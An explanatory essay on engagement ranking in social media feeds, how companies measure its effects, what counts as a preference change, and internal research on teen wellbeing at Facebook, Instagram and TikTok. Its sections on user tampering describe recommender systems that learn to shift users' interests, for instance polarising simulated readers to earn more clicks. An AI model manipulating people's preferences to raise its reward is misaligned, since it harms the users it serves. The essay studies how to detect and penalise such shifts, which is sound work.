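# What social media companies knew about changing their users, and what it means for AI assistants

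## How engagement ranking works and how companies measure its effects

Engagement ranking orders posts or videos by how much a particular user is predicted to engage with each one. Engagement means user behavior that a platform can measure, such as clicks, watch time, comments, shares and return visits. Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter) all build their main feeds largely this way. Some of these companies also studied how their feeds affected users, and leaks and lawsuits have made parts of that research public since 2021. Courts, regulators and critics have since argued over how responsible a company is for effects it had measured itself. The argument now extends to conversational AI assistants, which have more information about each user than feeds do and write the text the user reads.

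Platforms care about engagement mostly as a proxy for advertising revenue and users who come back. A company has no good way to trace either to the choice of one post at one moment, but it can measure clicks and watch time immediately for every item. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives this account in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). According to another essay from the institute, companies tune feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because these measure the attention they can sell to advertisers.

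### One pass through a feed

X is a convenient example because it publishes much of its ranking code. According to the documentation that X (2026) released in May, the software first fetches the user's recent likes, replies and shares and the list of accounts the user follows. It then gathers recent posts by those accounts, along with posts from anywhere on X that a similarity search matches to the user's history. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked or muted accounts. For each remaining post, a machine-learning model estimates how likely the user is to take each of fifteen actions. Most are positive, such as liking, replying or lingering, but they also include muting the author and reporting the post. By the August release, the number of actions was about sixty, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an outside reading of the code. The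 software combines the estimates into one score per post, lowers the scores of posts by authors who would otherwise appear repeatedly, and shows the user the highest-scoring posts in order.

Facebook's feed follows the same process. *How does News Feed predict what you want to see?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021) describes how a lightweight model cuts more than a thousand candidate posts per user to about 500, which heavier models then score. This all happens in the second or so that the feed takes to load.

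A system builds its user model from the user's history. The user model is whatever the system stores or infers about a person in order to predict or suit that person. Narayanan reduces prediction to one question: how did people similar to this user engage with posts similar to this post? The system judges similarity mostly by behaviour, so two users are alike if they have engaged with many of the same things. A common technique represents every user and every post as a point in a space of hundreds of dimensions, with points close together where past behaviour suggests a match. Age, language and location help when someone has just joined but soon matter much less. Narayanan estimates that a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of over half a million videos watched or skipped.

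Such a record can substitute for information that users never entered. Netflix customers complained that film thumbnails seemed to match their race, which the company does not ask about. Narayanan's explanation is that viewing history is enough to approximate it. But the model represents only what a user tends to do, and doesn't include whether the user was glad afterwards unless the company asks.

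The scoring step is a weighted sum. For a user *u* and an item *i*:

**Score(u, i) = Σₐ wₐ × P(a | u, i)**

Here *a* stands for each possible action, P(a | u, i) is the probability, predicted by machine learning, that this user takes that action on this item, and wₐ is the weight, or the value the company puts on the action. People choose the weights. Narayanan pieced together from leaked documents and Facebook's own descriptions that its staff set them by hand.

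An example with two posts shows how much that choice matters. Lada and colleagues imagine a user called Juan, who is more likely to "like" a friend's running video than an article about the Milky Way, but more likely to comment on the article than on the video. Suppose a like has weight 1 and the probabilities are as follows (the numbers are invented).

| | P(like) | P(comment) | Score if a comment weighs 5 | Score if a comment weighs 10 |
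|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running video | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Milky Way article | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The video ranks first at the lower weight, but the article moves ahead of it once a comment weighs more than 6, as it does at the higher weight. Juan's friends and habits are the same in both cases.

Real weights can be far more uneven than these. Under the formula Facebook introduced in 2018, a reshare counted thirty times as much as a like, until the company cut the reshare weight to 1.5 in 2020. Slashdot reported that X added its weights to its published code in August 2026, and X keeps changing them. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an outside analysis of the releases, Mick lists a weight of 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for a tap on "not interested", which has changed four times since August.

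The platform logs whether the user reacts or scrolls on, and uses the log to train the next round of predictions. In 2023, Twitter described a ranking model that it retrained continuously on users' interactions with tweets. The log is an imperfect measure of taste because people pay more attention to whatever is at the top, so engineers have to separate interest in a post from the effect of its position. The log also lacks reactions to posts that earlier rankings kept out of sight. Platforms mix in unfamiliar material to learn whether a user likes it, and Narayanan notes that this may also lead the user to acquire new interests. If a user watches more and more fitness videos, engineers can't tell from the log whether the feed discovered that interest or cultivated it.

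### How a company finds out what its ranking does

Reading the code does not resolve that ambiguity. When Twitter became the first major platform to publish its engagement formula, Narayanan complained in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that outsiders still could not learn what they most wanted to know, which only Twitter could find out, and only if it had run the tests.

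Companies need tests to learn whether a feed caused a change in a user, because they can't observe what would have happened to the same user under a different feed. Instagram's engineers had this problem with notifications. They could send a given notification or drop it, but they couldn't observe both outcomes, so they sent or dropped each one at random (Meta, 2022).

Social media companies routinely measure the effects of a product change with A/B tests. A company randomly assigns users to two versions of the product and compares the groups. Because the assignment is random, any difference between the groups' averages that is larger than chance would produce is an effect of the change. A/B tests are the best internal evidence on the narrow question of whether a change caused a difference.

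Short experiments can miss effects that take time to appear. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested a new ranking signal on a social media platform for 14 days. A test that short can show a decrease when the long-term effect is an increase, or the reverse. Facebook data scientists quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023) sent some users only a few notifications, and those users' activity on the site fell at first. Over a year, it gradually recovered and ended higher than it would have been with the usual number of notifications.

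A company that records only engagement learns nothing about users' moods. Even when the average effect is near zero, a small group may be seriously harmed. The method also assumes that one user's treatment doesn't affect other users. Narayanan argues that this assumption fails completely for damage to democracy or public debate, because such damage affects both groups and people who never use the platform, so comparing the groups may show no effect however long the experiment runs.

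To measure a feature's long-term effects, a company can use a holdout group, a small random set of users whom it keeps away from the feature for years and compares with everyone else. Since 2013 Facebook has shown no ads in the main feed to 0.5 per cent of its users. It assigns them to this group at sign-up, using a scrambled form of the account number, and never changes the assignment. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, several of them Meta employees, offered 53,083 people from the two groups a randomly chosen amount of cash to leave Facebook for a month (*The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, 2025). From the pattern of refusals, they estimated that the median user would want $31.95 to leave if they saw no ads and $31.04 if they did. A difference this small could easily be due to chance, and the study was large enough that it would probably have detected a difference of $3.18 or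 more. By this measure, ads hardly changed what Facebook was worth to its users.

The paper cautions that its experiment measured what happens when one person stops seeing ads while everyone else still sees them. If all ads vanished, prices, products and the content on Facebook would change too. Experiments on ranking have the same limitation, because a user moved to a chronological feed still reads posts by people who write for the ranked one. A holdout also measures only the effect of what it withholds, so keeping ads from people shows nothing about the effects of ranking.

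Deactivation studies take away the whole product. Researchers usually pay some volunteers to close their accounts for a week or a month and compare them with volunteers who stay. Meta ran one in 2020 with the survey firm Nielsen, called Project Mercury. According to internal documents quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The filings allege that Meta then stopped the work and dismissed the result as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company. TechSpot reports that at least one researcher on the project disagreed and argued internally that the study pointed to a causal link with social comparison.

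Meta's methodological objection has some force. People who quit Facebook know that they have quit, and if they have read for years that it makes users miserable, they may report feeling better for that reason. Random assignment does not fix this, because there is no placebo for a missing app. The objection is a reason to give the finding less weight and to run a better study, but it is not evidence that the effect is absent. A more serious limit for studying ranking is that deactivation removes the feed, the notifications and the messages from friends all at once, and frees up time for something else, so it cannot show which of these changes is responsible for any effect. Drop-out is another problem. Of 381 people to whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues emailed a real offer, 170 accepted and 113 lasted the month.

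User surveys can measure what logs miss, including regret, loneliness and the wish to stop. On their own, they show how many people report something, and perhaps that heavy users report it more, but not what causes it. Late-night scrolling may ruin sleep, or people may scroll because they cannot sleep. The results also depend on who answers. In the Facebook ads study, only 3.1 per cent of people in the ad-free group who saw the invitation finished the survey, and 2.4 per cent of those in the other group.

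Surveys provide much stronger evidence when a randomised test uses the answers as its outcome. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Meta asked random users, in the middle of the video feed, how well the clip they had just seen matched their interests. Only 48.3 per cent of the videos that Meta's older rules had classed as a match were a match according to users. Meta trained a model on the answers, weighted to correct for who had replied, added its predictions to the ranking score and tested the change on more than 10 million people. High ratings rose by 5.4 per cent and total engagement by 5.2 per cent. A company can therefore measure the gap between what people engage with and what they say interests them, and partly close it. Meta did not ask whether viewers were glad they had spent the evening watching.

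Test accounts let researchers study a feed without involving real users. An employee or outside researcher opens a new account, gives it an age and a few interests, follows a fixed rule about what to click, and records what the feed shows over the following days. If two accounts differ in only one respect and their feeds keep differing over repeated trials, the ranking system produced the difference. This method gives good evidence of what a platform delivers and how quickly, but none of how the material affects people, because a test account has no mood or opinions to change. Real users also get bored and move on in ways that a fixed rule does not imitate.

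Lawsuits have added staff emails and chat messages to the evidence. A message in which an employee calls the product harmful shows what that employee believed. Unless it is based on a test, it is weak evidence that the product caused harm, though it may matter a great deal when a court decides what the company knew.

### The period, and the sense of "precedent"

Recommendation systems began in online shops. Amazon had one at scale by the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000, but social media companies did not seriously adopt them until the 2010s. In 2010 Facebook still ordered its feed with a short formula that engineers wrote by hand. YouTube switched its target from clicks to watch time in 2012, because ranking by clicks had filled the site with misleading thumbnails. In 2016 Twitter introduced a ranked feed and ByteDance launched TikTok, which was built around a recommendation algorithm.

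Outsiders first saw Facebook's weights and research in detail in 2021, when a former employee, Frances Haugen, released documents she had copied. Lawsuits have since revealed more. *We're basically pushers* (The Markup, January 2026) described two California cases against the owners of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat, which targeted the companies' design and marketing decisions more than the content of posts. Trials followed that year. By September, under legal pressure from almost all the state attorneys general, Meta had agreed to new features and settings for teenagers, according to *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026).

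The social media cases have set little legal precedent that later courts must follow or at least consider, because most of the American ones ended in settlements or are on appeal. They are a precedent for AI assistants in a looser sense, because lawyers, regulators and critics worked out a way of reasoning from what a company had measured to what it owed its users. Others may accept or reject that reasoning when the product is a chatbot.

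## When a change in a user counts as a preference change

Whether a feed discovered an interest or cultivated it depends partly on what "preference" means, and researchers use the word loosely. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, complain that it sometimes covers a user's beliefs, mood or psychological traits as well as likes and dislikes. In the strict sense, a preference change is a lasting change in what a person wants, likes or values. Arguments about feeds often confuse this with four other things: learning a taste the user already has, changing a mood, changing a belief or political view, and creating compulsive use. Each needs its own evidence, so a company that has measured one may know nothing about the others.

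### Five things that look alike in a log

When a system learns about a taste that a user already has, only its model of the user changes. For example, a viewer who has always liked slow nature films but never searched for one watches the first one her feed offers to the end. Cases where the viewer didn't know she had the taste are harder to classify. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models a consumer who can find out what she values only by trying things, while a provider decides what she gets to try. She learns what she likes from varied experience, but narrow or bundled experience can leave her mistaken. Discovering a taste this way still counts as learning if she would have enjoyed the thing in any fair trial. As a rough test, enjoyment that is high from the first encounter suggests an existing taste, and enjoyment that grows with each exposure suggests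 a new one, although some things, like opera, take practice to enjoy.

Suppose a viewer who disliked horror films kept getting them in her recommendations, and after some months she loves them and is glad of it. This is a preference change, and it may be a good one. Ashton and Franklin argue that nobody can separate welcome shifts from unwelcome ones without knowing the user's meta-preferences, meaning her preferences about her own preferences. In an economic model by Samsun Knight, recommendations that sometimes miss listeners' tastes can leave them better off in the long run, because they introduce people to things they turn out to like.

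Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could in principle change the meta-preference too, so her being glad doesn't settle the matter. People also care how they came by a preference. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) counts learning and deliberate self-cultivation as acceptable routes, and manipulation and induced addiction as unacceptable ones. It would be fairer to ask whether the horror fan would have agreed at the outset if she had understood what the feed was likely to do. More people would probably agree to acquire a taste for a new film genre than to become angrier about politics.

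A mood can be defined as a state that passes once its cause has gone, but it is hard to recognise in a log. Someone who watches sad clips during a bad week may leave the same record as someone who likes sad clips. Boredom causes the same difficulty. In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers rate comics from five series on a nine-point scale. Two groups saw equal numbers from each series, but in a different order, and their average enjoyment of one series differed by 0.57 points. The researchers concluded that preferences are not fixed, even over less than half an hour. But readers may only have tired of one series for the moment. If the effect was gone by the next morning, it was not a preference change in the strict sense. Effects on mood can still be serious, and a feed that left someone miserable every evening for a year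 could do more harm than one that changed her taste in films.

Beliefs are about how the world is, and preferences are about how a person would like it to be. Political views usually contain both. Suppose a voter has watched crime clips for months and now ranks crime as the most important issue. She may have come to believe that crime has risen, or she may value safety more than she used to. Accurate crime figures might reverse the change in her beliefs but would do little to reverse a change in what she values. A survey that asks only which issues matter most won't show which change occurred.

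Compulsive use is use that continues despite the user's considered wish to stop or cut down. A student who watches videos for forty minutes a day and has repeatedly tried to quit may be a compulsive user, while a retired man who happily watches for four hours is not. Guilty pleasures are harder to classify. Ashton and Franklin describe someone who enjoys a film and wishes he didn't, but they add that he may not want to lose the taste. Embarrassment about a habit therefore doesn't make it compulsive unless the person also wants to do less and fails to.

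*Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) analysed about a million interactions by 10,000 volunteers on a short-video platform. It found stronger addiction-like patterns there than in shopping recommendations, though such records don't show which users wanted to stop.

### What to compare the user with

Even without a feed, people change as they get older, make friends, move house and tire of things. An induced shift is only the part of a change that would not have happened without the system's choices. Even in a randomised test, someone has to decide what the comparison group sees, and the measured shift can depend heavily on that decision.

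In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid American X users to spend about seven weeks on either the ranked feed or the chronological one, chosen at random (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). 4,965 people completed the study. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one ended up 0.12 standard deviations more conservative, on a combined index of policy priorities and views on current events, than those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one made no detectable difference to users' views. Party allegiance and hostility to the other party did not change in either group.

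A company that tested its ranking only by switching it off for existing users would have found no political effect. The researchers think this is because the ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them afterwards. The comparison has a weakness, because only 24 per cent of participants had been using the chronological feed, and people who choose it may react differently to ranking. The researchers' results held up after they adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but they could not rule out differences in personality.

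A sound experiment can show that recommendations change what people choose without showing whether they change what people like. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week Netflix experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. Netflix showed each group one category more often, such as television series rather than films. This design isolates the effect of recommendations on users' choices, but to find out whether their tastes changed, Netflix would have to give every group the same recommendations afterwards and check whether their choices still differed.

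### A ranker that gains by changing a taste

An invented example shows why a ranking system might change a user's tastes without anyone asking it to. In each session, the system shows her either a calm item or an outrage item. Her probability of engaging with a calm item stays at 0.5. For outrage items, the probability starts at 0.3 and rises by 0.1 after each one she sees, up to 0.9.

| Session | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Expected total |
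|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm every time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Outrage every time | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 6.9 |

A one-step ranker considers only the next session, so it shows a calm item, which has 0.5 expected engagements compared with 0.3 for outrage. The user has still seen no outrage, so these numbers are the same in the next session and the ranker makes the same choice. After ten sessions, it has 5.0 expected engagements. A ranker that plans ten sessions ahead compares that 5.0 with 6.9 for outrage and shows outrage from the start. It gets less engagement at first, but the two totals are equal after five sessions, at 2.5 each, and outrage is ahead from the sixth.

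A company can still have this problem if its ranker doesn't plan ahead. The one-step ranker has no incentive to cultivate a taste for outrage, but suppose it shows the user outrage three times as part of a platform's routine trials of unfamiliar material. The probability that she engages with outrage is now 0.6, which is more than 0.5, so the ranker switches to outrage and stays there. She ends up with the same taste as she would under a ranker that plans ahead, and if the three trials come first, the one-step ranker also ends with 6.9. (This assumes that its predictions keep up with the user. A ranker that averaged over all her past reactions to outrage would estimate 0.4 after three trials, and would need six before it switched.)

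Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, formally describe the planning case. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximize its reward over time, and YouTube and Meta have both worked on recommenders of this kind. The reward is typically some measure of engagement. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that the system's record of a user leaves out much of what drives her clicks. They imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice out of interest and Bob because his friends were in the photographs. Their records are identical, but only Alice is likely to click on an article about federal politics. Recommendations can change these hidden interests, which in turn affect later clicks. The system can therefore also earn reward by changing the user so that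 later recommendations succeed more often.

They call this user tampering, and distinguish whether a system could learn it from whether a trained system does it. User tampering is learnable if the system can raise its expected reward by influencing the user's hidden interests. A trained system exploits it if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect later preferences. This test also uses a baseline, but it compares two versions of the system.

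They then built a simulation in which a recommender offers a user thirty articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Simulated users who see articles from the opposing side become more likely to click on articles from their own side. The trained system spent roughly the first quarter of the articles finding out which way a user leaned. If the user was left-wing, it then showed mostly right-wing articles, which drew few clicks. For the second half, it showed left-wing articles to the user, who was by then more partisan. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It didn't try to shift centrists, since it could gain nothing by influencing them.

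Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulation, so the result shows that a learning algorithm can find and use such an effect, but not how strong it is in real people. They also say that they use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably. Their model represents a change in the user as a change in the probability of a click, which in a real person could reflect a taste, a belief or a passing mood. A much cruder recommender, which chose at random for the first third of the sequence and then stuck with the most successful source, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training kept producing tampering even though it was hardly needed. More hopefully, this could mean that a company might be able to give up tampering without losing much.

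### Estimating shifts before deployment

Before releasing a ranking system, a company would ideally find out whether it will change its users. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a three-step method for doing this.

The first is to predict the shift. They represent a user's preferences at step t as a list of numbers, uₜ, and each item as another list, x. The item's value to that user is x·uₜ, found by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results. They assume a choice rule under which users are more likely to pick items they value more. They then train a neural network on past feeds and choices to infer the preferences that would make each user's next choice likely. To test a new ranking system, the company lets it recommend items to this model, simulates a choice, adds the choice to the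 history and repeats. Many such runs forecast how users' preferences would change, without exposing anyone to the new system.

Next, the company needs some idea of which shifts are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define good ones. They list a few "safe shifts" that they trust not to be especially harmful, and treat large departures from them as warnings. The simplest is no change at all from the user's initial preferences. But people do change, so they add an estimate of "natural" change. Ideally this would be how someone's tastes developed if she could see and consider everything available. Since nobody can, they substitute the tastes she would develop with a recommender that picks at random. If sₜ stands for her preferences under a safe shift, the distance from it is:

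**D = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·sₜ]**

Here xₜ is the item she chose at step t, and E is the average over possible outcomes. D is large when she values the items she chose much more than she would have if her tastes had developed safely.

The last step is to train the recommender with a penalty for that distance. In the experiments, its reward gave equal weight to the value of the chosen items under the user's current tastes, her initial tastes, and the tastes she would have had with random recommendations. The results below come from simulated users, whose preferences Carroll and colleagues knew because they had programmed them. Small discrepancies in the sums come from the published figures.

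| Recommender | By current tastes (engagement) | By initial tastes | By random-feed tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Planning ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One-step, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Planning ahead, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the recommender that planned ahead got the most engagement, but the items it showed had slightly negative value by the users' original tastes. The one-step recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly. With the penalty, the planning recommender stayed much closer to the safe shifts. Its engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few companies that sell advertising would agree. The penalised version's high sum is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers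 trained it to maximise that sum.

In a further test, the researchers trained the recommenders on the learned model of users instead of the programmed users. The estimates still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, which is what a company would most need from them. But the estimates put the unpenalised recommender's sum at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36, making that recommender look much safer than it was.

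Nobody could have calculated the true figure for real users, because their preferences can't be observed directly. Carroll and colleagues therefore had to use a simulation, and they chose one in which a planning recommender would have a reason to manipulate people. A company could gain some confidence in the model by checking whether it predicts real clicks, but different accounts of what people want can predict the same clicks. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann that an observer can't infer both what someone wants and how rationally she pursues it from behaviour alone, without making assumptions about what is rational.

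Random recommendations are also a questionable standard for natural change, because a catalogue full of outrage makes a taste for outrage look natural. In the calm-and-outrage example, ten sessions of outrage raise the probability of engaging with it from 0.3 to 0.9. Compared with a feed that shows only calm items, the induced shift is 0.6. But a feed that picked between the two at random would bring the user to about 0.78 on average, so compared with that baseline the shift is only about 0.12. The penalty has the same problem. If the ranker gets equal credit for engagement by current and initial tastes, calm wins by 10.0 to 9.9. Adding the random-feed term puts outrage ahead by 15.1 to 15.0.

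Ashton and Franklin also object that the method would penalise a change the horror fan welcomes, because she has moved a long way from her initial tastes, and perhaps from where random recommendations would have taken her. Carroll and colleagues accept that it will sometimes penalise harmless systems, and present this as a drawback of being cautious. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) suggests that the difficulty is not limited to their method. It compared eight ways of defining what a system should aim for when it can influence what people want, and found that each either could permit undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical.

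### Tests on real users

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a site that resembled YouTube and gave some participants more partisan recommendations than others. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, they detected no polarising effect on attitudes. This is evidence against the idea that a few partisan videos are enough to radicalise an ordinary viewer. It is much weaker evidence about gradual change, since participants watched for an average of only 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*.

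The closest real counterpart to the three exploratory exposures is a 2022 experiment in which one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to get people to go to bed. For about a week, the platform slightly boosted the ranking of short videos in which celebrities told viewers to get some sleep. It did this between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group, and stopped for each user once one reminder had appeared. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed a sample of 200,000 users in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. They found that late-night use in the group that received the boost was 14.75 per cent higher than in the comparison group during the campaign, and still 3.6 per cent higher eight weeks later.

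Luo and colleagues think the ranking system changed more than the users did. In their view, it had shown some users too little celebrity material to detect that they liked it, and those users' reactions to the reminder corrected the mistake. To test this, they separated what the system recommended from how often users watched what it recommended. Recommendations shifted most towards categories that celebrity fans already tended to watch. Users also became more willing to watch what they were shown, but this increase was spread across categories. These results fit the idea that the system learned users' existing tastes better than the idea that users developed a new enthusiasm for celebrities, although Luo and colleagues can't rule out that the videos made people fonder of the platform as a whole.

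The size of the effect is a reason for caution. Only 18 per cent of the boosted group saw a reminder, compared with 2 per cent of the others. If those extra viewers account for the whole difference, a single clip of under thirty seconds nearly doubled their late-night use. The proposed mechanism also looks small for an effect of that size, because celebrity videos made up about 2 per cent of recommendations and that share grew by only about a seventieth during the campaign. Since the feeds stayed different after the boost ended, the lasting increase in use doesn't show that anyone's tastes had changed. The researchers measured usage and not wellbeing, so they could not tell whether the people who stayed up later were glad they had.

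## What companies' research showed about mood and compulsive use

Facebook, Instagram and TikTok have used experiments, surveys and interviews to study their users' moods or how hard they found it to stop using the apps. Facebook itself published one of the earliest of these experiments.

### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users without telling them. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014), by a Facebook data scientist and two researchers then at Cornell University, describes the test. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word from a standard list. In one group, each positive post had a chance of being left out each time the user viewed the feed, and that chance ranged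 from 10 to 90 per cent depending on the user. Another group lost negative posts in the same way. Each of these groups had a comparison group that lost a similar share of posts at random.

Users who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own updates, and used negative words slightly more often. Users who saw fewer negative posts did the reverse. The two largest effects were 0.02 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much people differ from each other, and a shift of 0.02 would move a person from the 50th percentile to just below the 51st. The paper lists the smallest effect as 0.001, but its test statistic implies about 0.01.

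The experiment measured words, and people can write more gloomily without feeling worse. Kramer and colleagues argue that simple copying can't explain why people wrote more positively when they saw fewer negative posts, but it could explain at least part of the effect, because removing negative posts makes the feed more positive on average. Friends' cheerful posts seemed to make people slightly more cheerful, which contradicts the theory that other people's happiness is depressing by comparison. Instagram's later research suggested the opposite, though it concerned a photo-sharing app and mostly teenagers.

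The paper treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Cornell's ethics board had decided that it did not need to review the project because Facebook had run it for internal purposes. After public criticism, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that federal rules on human-subjects research did not bind a private company. He was still concerned that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out.

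Facebook had run the test to find out whether emotional posts were more engaging, and it tested ranking changes continually, so the objection applies to much more than this one study. However, the secrecy had a scientific advantage, because users who didn't know their feeds had changed could not have felt better or worse just because they expected to.

### Instagram's research on teenagers

In September 2021, The Wall Street Journal (2021) published findings from Facebook's internal studies, which Frances Haugen had copied. The most quoted line came from a 2019 slide: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Facebook responded by releasing two of the slide decks with its comments on each slide.

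Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1* explains where the figure came from. Instagram surveyed users in six countries, including fewer than 4,000 teenagers. Each person answered six yes-or-no questions, chosen at random from 22, about bad experiences in the past 30 days, whether online or offline. Those who said yes at least once then answered follow-up questions about one of those experiences, including whether Instagram had made it better, worse or neither. Fewer than 150 teenage girls answered the follow-up questions about body image. In *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, Facebook's head of research, Raychoudhury (2021), reported that 22 per cent of them chose better and 45.5 per cent chose no impact. That leaves about 32.5 per cent who chose worse, or fewer than 50 girls.

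The figure therefore describes only girls who already had a problem with their body image. If 40 per cent of all girls had one (an invented number), 13 per cent of all girls would have blamed Instagram for making it worse. The sample was also small and not random. Even a random sample of 150 would have a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points either way.

Raychoudhury pointed out that on the slide's other 11 issues, more of the affected girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Among girls who had felt lonely, 51 per cent said it made things better and 13 per cent said it made them worse. But she also stressed that the research did not measure cause and effect. If girls' own judgements are too unreliable to show that Instagram harms body image, they can't show that it relieves loneliness either. The survey does show that a sizeable minority of girls with body image problems believed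 Instagram was making those problems worse.

It also asked about "problematic use", which is close to compulsive use. About 30 per cent of the users who reported it said Instagram made it worse. In its comments, Facebook adds that the difference between the number of users who said "better" and the number who said "worse" may have been due to chance.

A second deck, from October 2019, drew on interviews with 40 teenagers whom Instagram had recruited because they were struggling, and on a survey of 2,605 teenagers in the United States and Britain. The Journal reported that among teenagers with suicidal thoughts, 6 per cent of Americans and 13 per cent of Britons traced those thoughts to Instagram. According to Facebook, the researchers had calculated these percentages only among teenagers who said that at least one of their problems had started on the app. In the whole survey, 16 people, or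 0.6 per cent, said they had suicidal thoughts that began on Instagram.

Some outside researchers thought the studies added little. The psychologist Candice Odgers told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public (2021), that large peer-reviewed studies of young people and media had mostly found no link with wellbeing.

According to The Wall Street Journal, senior executives had reviewed the research and a 2020 presentation to Mark Zuckerberg cited it, but Facebook did not share it with academics and lawmakers who asked. Instagram added wellbeing guides, resources on body image and a way to report posts about eating disorders. It also tested hiding the number of likes on posts, which teenagers had described as a source of anxiety. This project, called Daisy, was introduced in November 2019, according to Harvard's Shorenstein Center. The Journal reported that the test did not change overall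 measures of wellbeing. Instagram later let users choose whether to hide likes. The test was better evidence about the effect of one feature than anything in the two decks, and it suggests that removing what teenagers blame for their anxiety may not relieve it.

### The survey of bad experiences

Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who had returned to advise Instagram, thought the company was counting the wrong thing when it publicly reported the share of views that went to posts that broke its rules. In 2021, the team he advised surveyed roughly 238,000 Instagram users about particular bad experiences on the app in the previous seven days. Thirteen per cent of respondents under 16 had received unwanted sexual advances, 26 per cent had seen hostility towards someone because of race, religion or identity, and more than a fifth had felt worse about themselves because of other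 people's posts. That October, Béjar wrote to Zuckerberg and other executives about the problem. In November 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that the company had known about these harms and failed to act.

Meta replied that surveys of users' perceptions and counts of rule-breaking posts measure different things, and that it acts on both. Both measures can be accurate. If one in every 2,000 views is of a bullying post, a teenager who sees 2,000 posts a week will see an average of one bullying post a week.

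Béjar's survey avoids the main problem with the "one in three" figure, because its percentages aren't limited to people who already had a problem. It also asked about recent events, which people remember better. But most of the questions were about what had happened to users, not how it affected them. The question about feeling worse still relied on users to judge what caused their feelings.

### TikTok on habits and time limits

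Fourteen attorneys general sued TikTok in October 2024, after an investigation that gave them access to internal documents under confidentiality agreements. They blacked out the confidential passages, but in Kentucky's complaint the text underneath could still be copied, and Kentucky Public Radio recovered about 30 pages of it. A judge then sealed the complaint. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) describes the passages, which were mostly the state's summaries of TikTok's research and messages.

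The best-known finding is TikTok's, that users form a habit after watching 260 videos. Kentucky's lawyers added that this could take less than 35 minutes, after which an average user was "likely to become addicted". MediaPost's *Kentucky AG Leaks TikTok Data About Metrics, Teen Addiction* quotes their calculation, which assumes every video lasts 8 seconds. At 30 seconds each, 260 videos would take more than two hours. A habit is also different from an addiction, and it is compulsive use only if the person wants to stop. If TikTok got the number by comparing users who kept coming back with users who didn't, it may only show that people who like the app watch more of it.

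TikTok's researchers wrote that compulsive use "correlates with" anxiety and with poorer memory and empathy, and that it interferes with sleep, work and relationships. This shows the company had identified compulsive use as a problem, but not that the app caused the anxiety.

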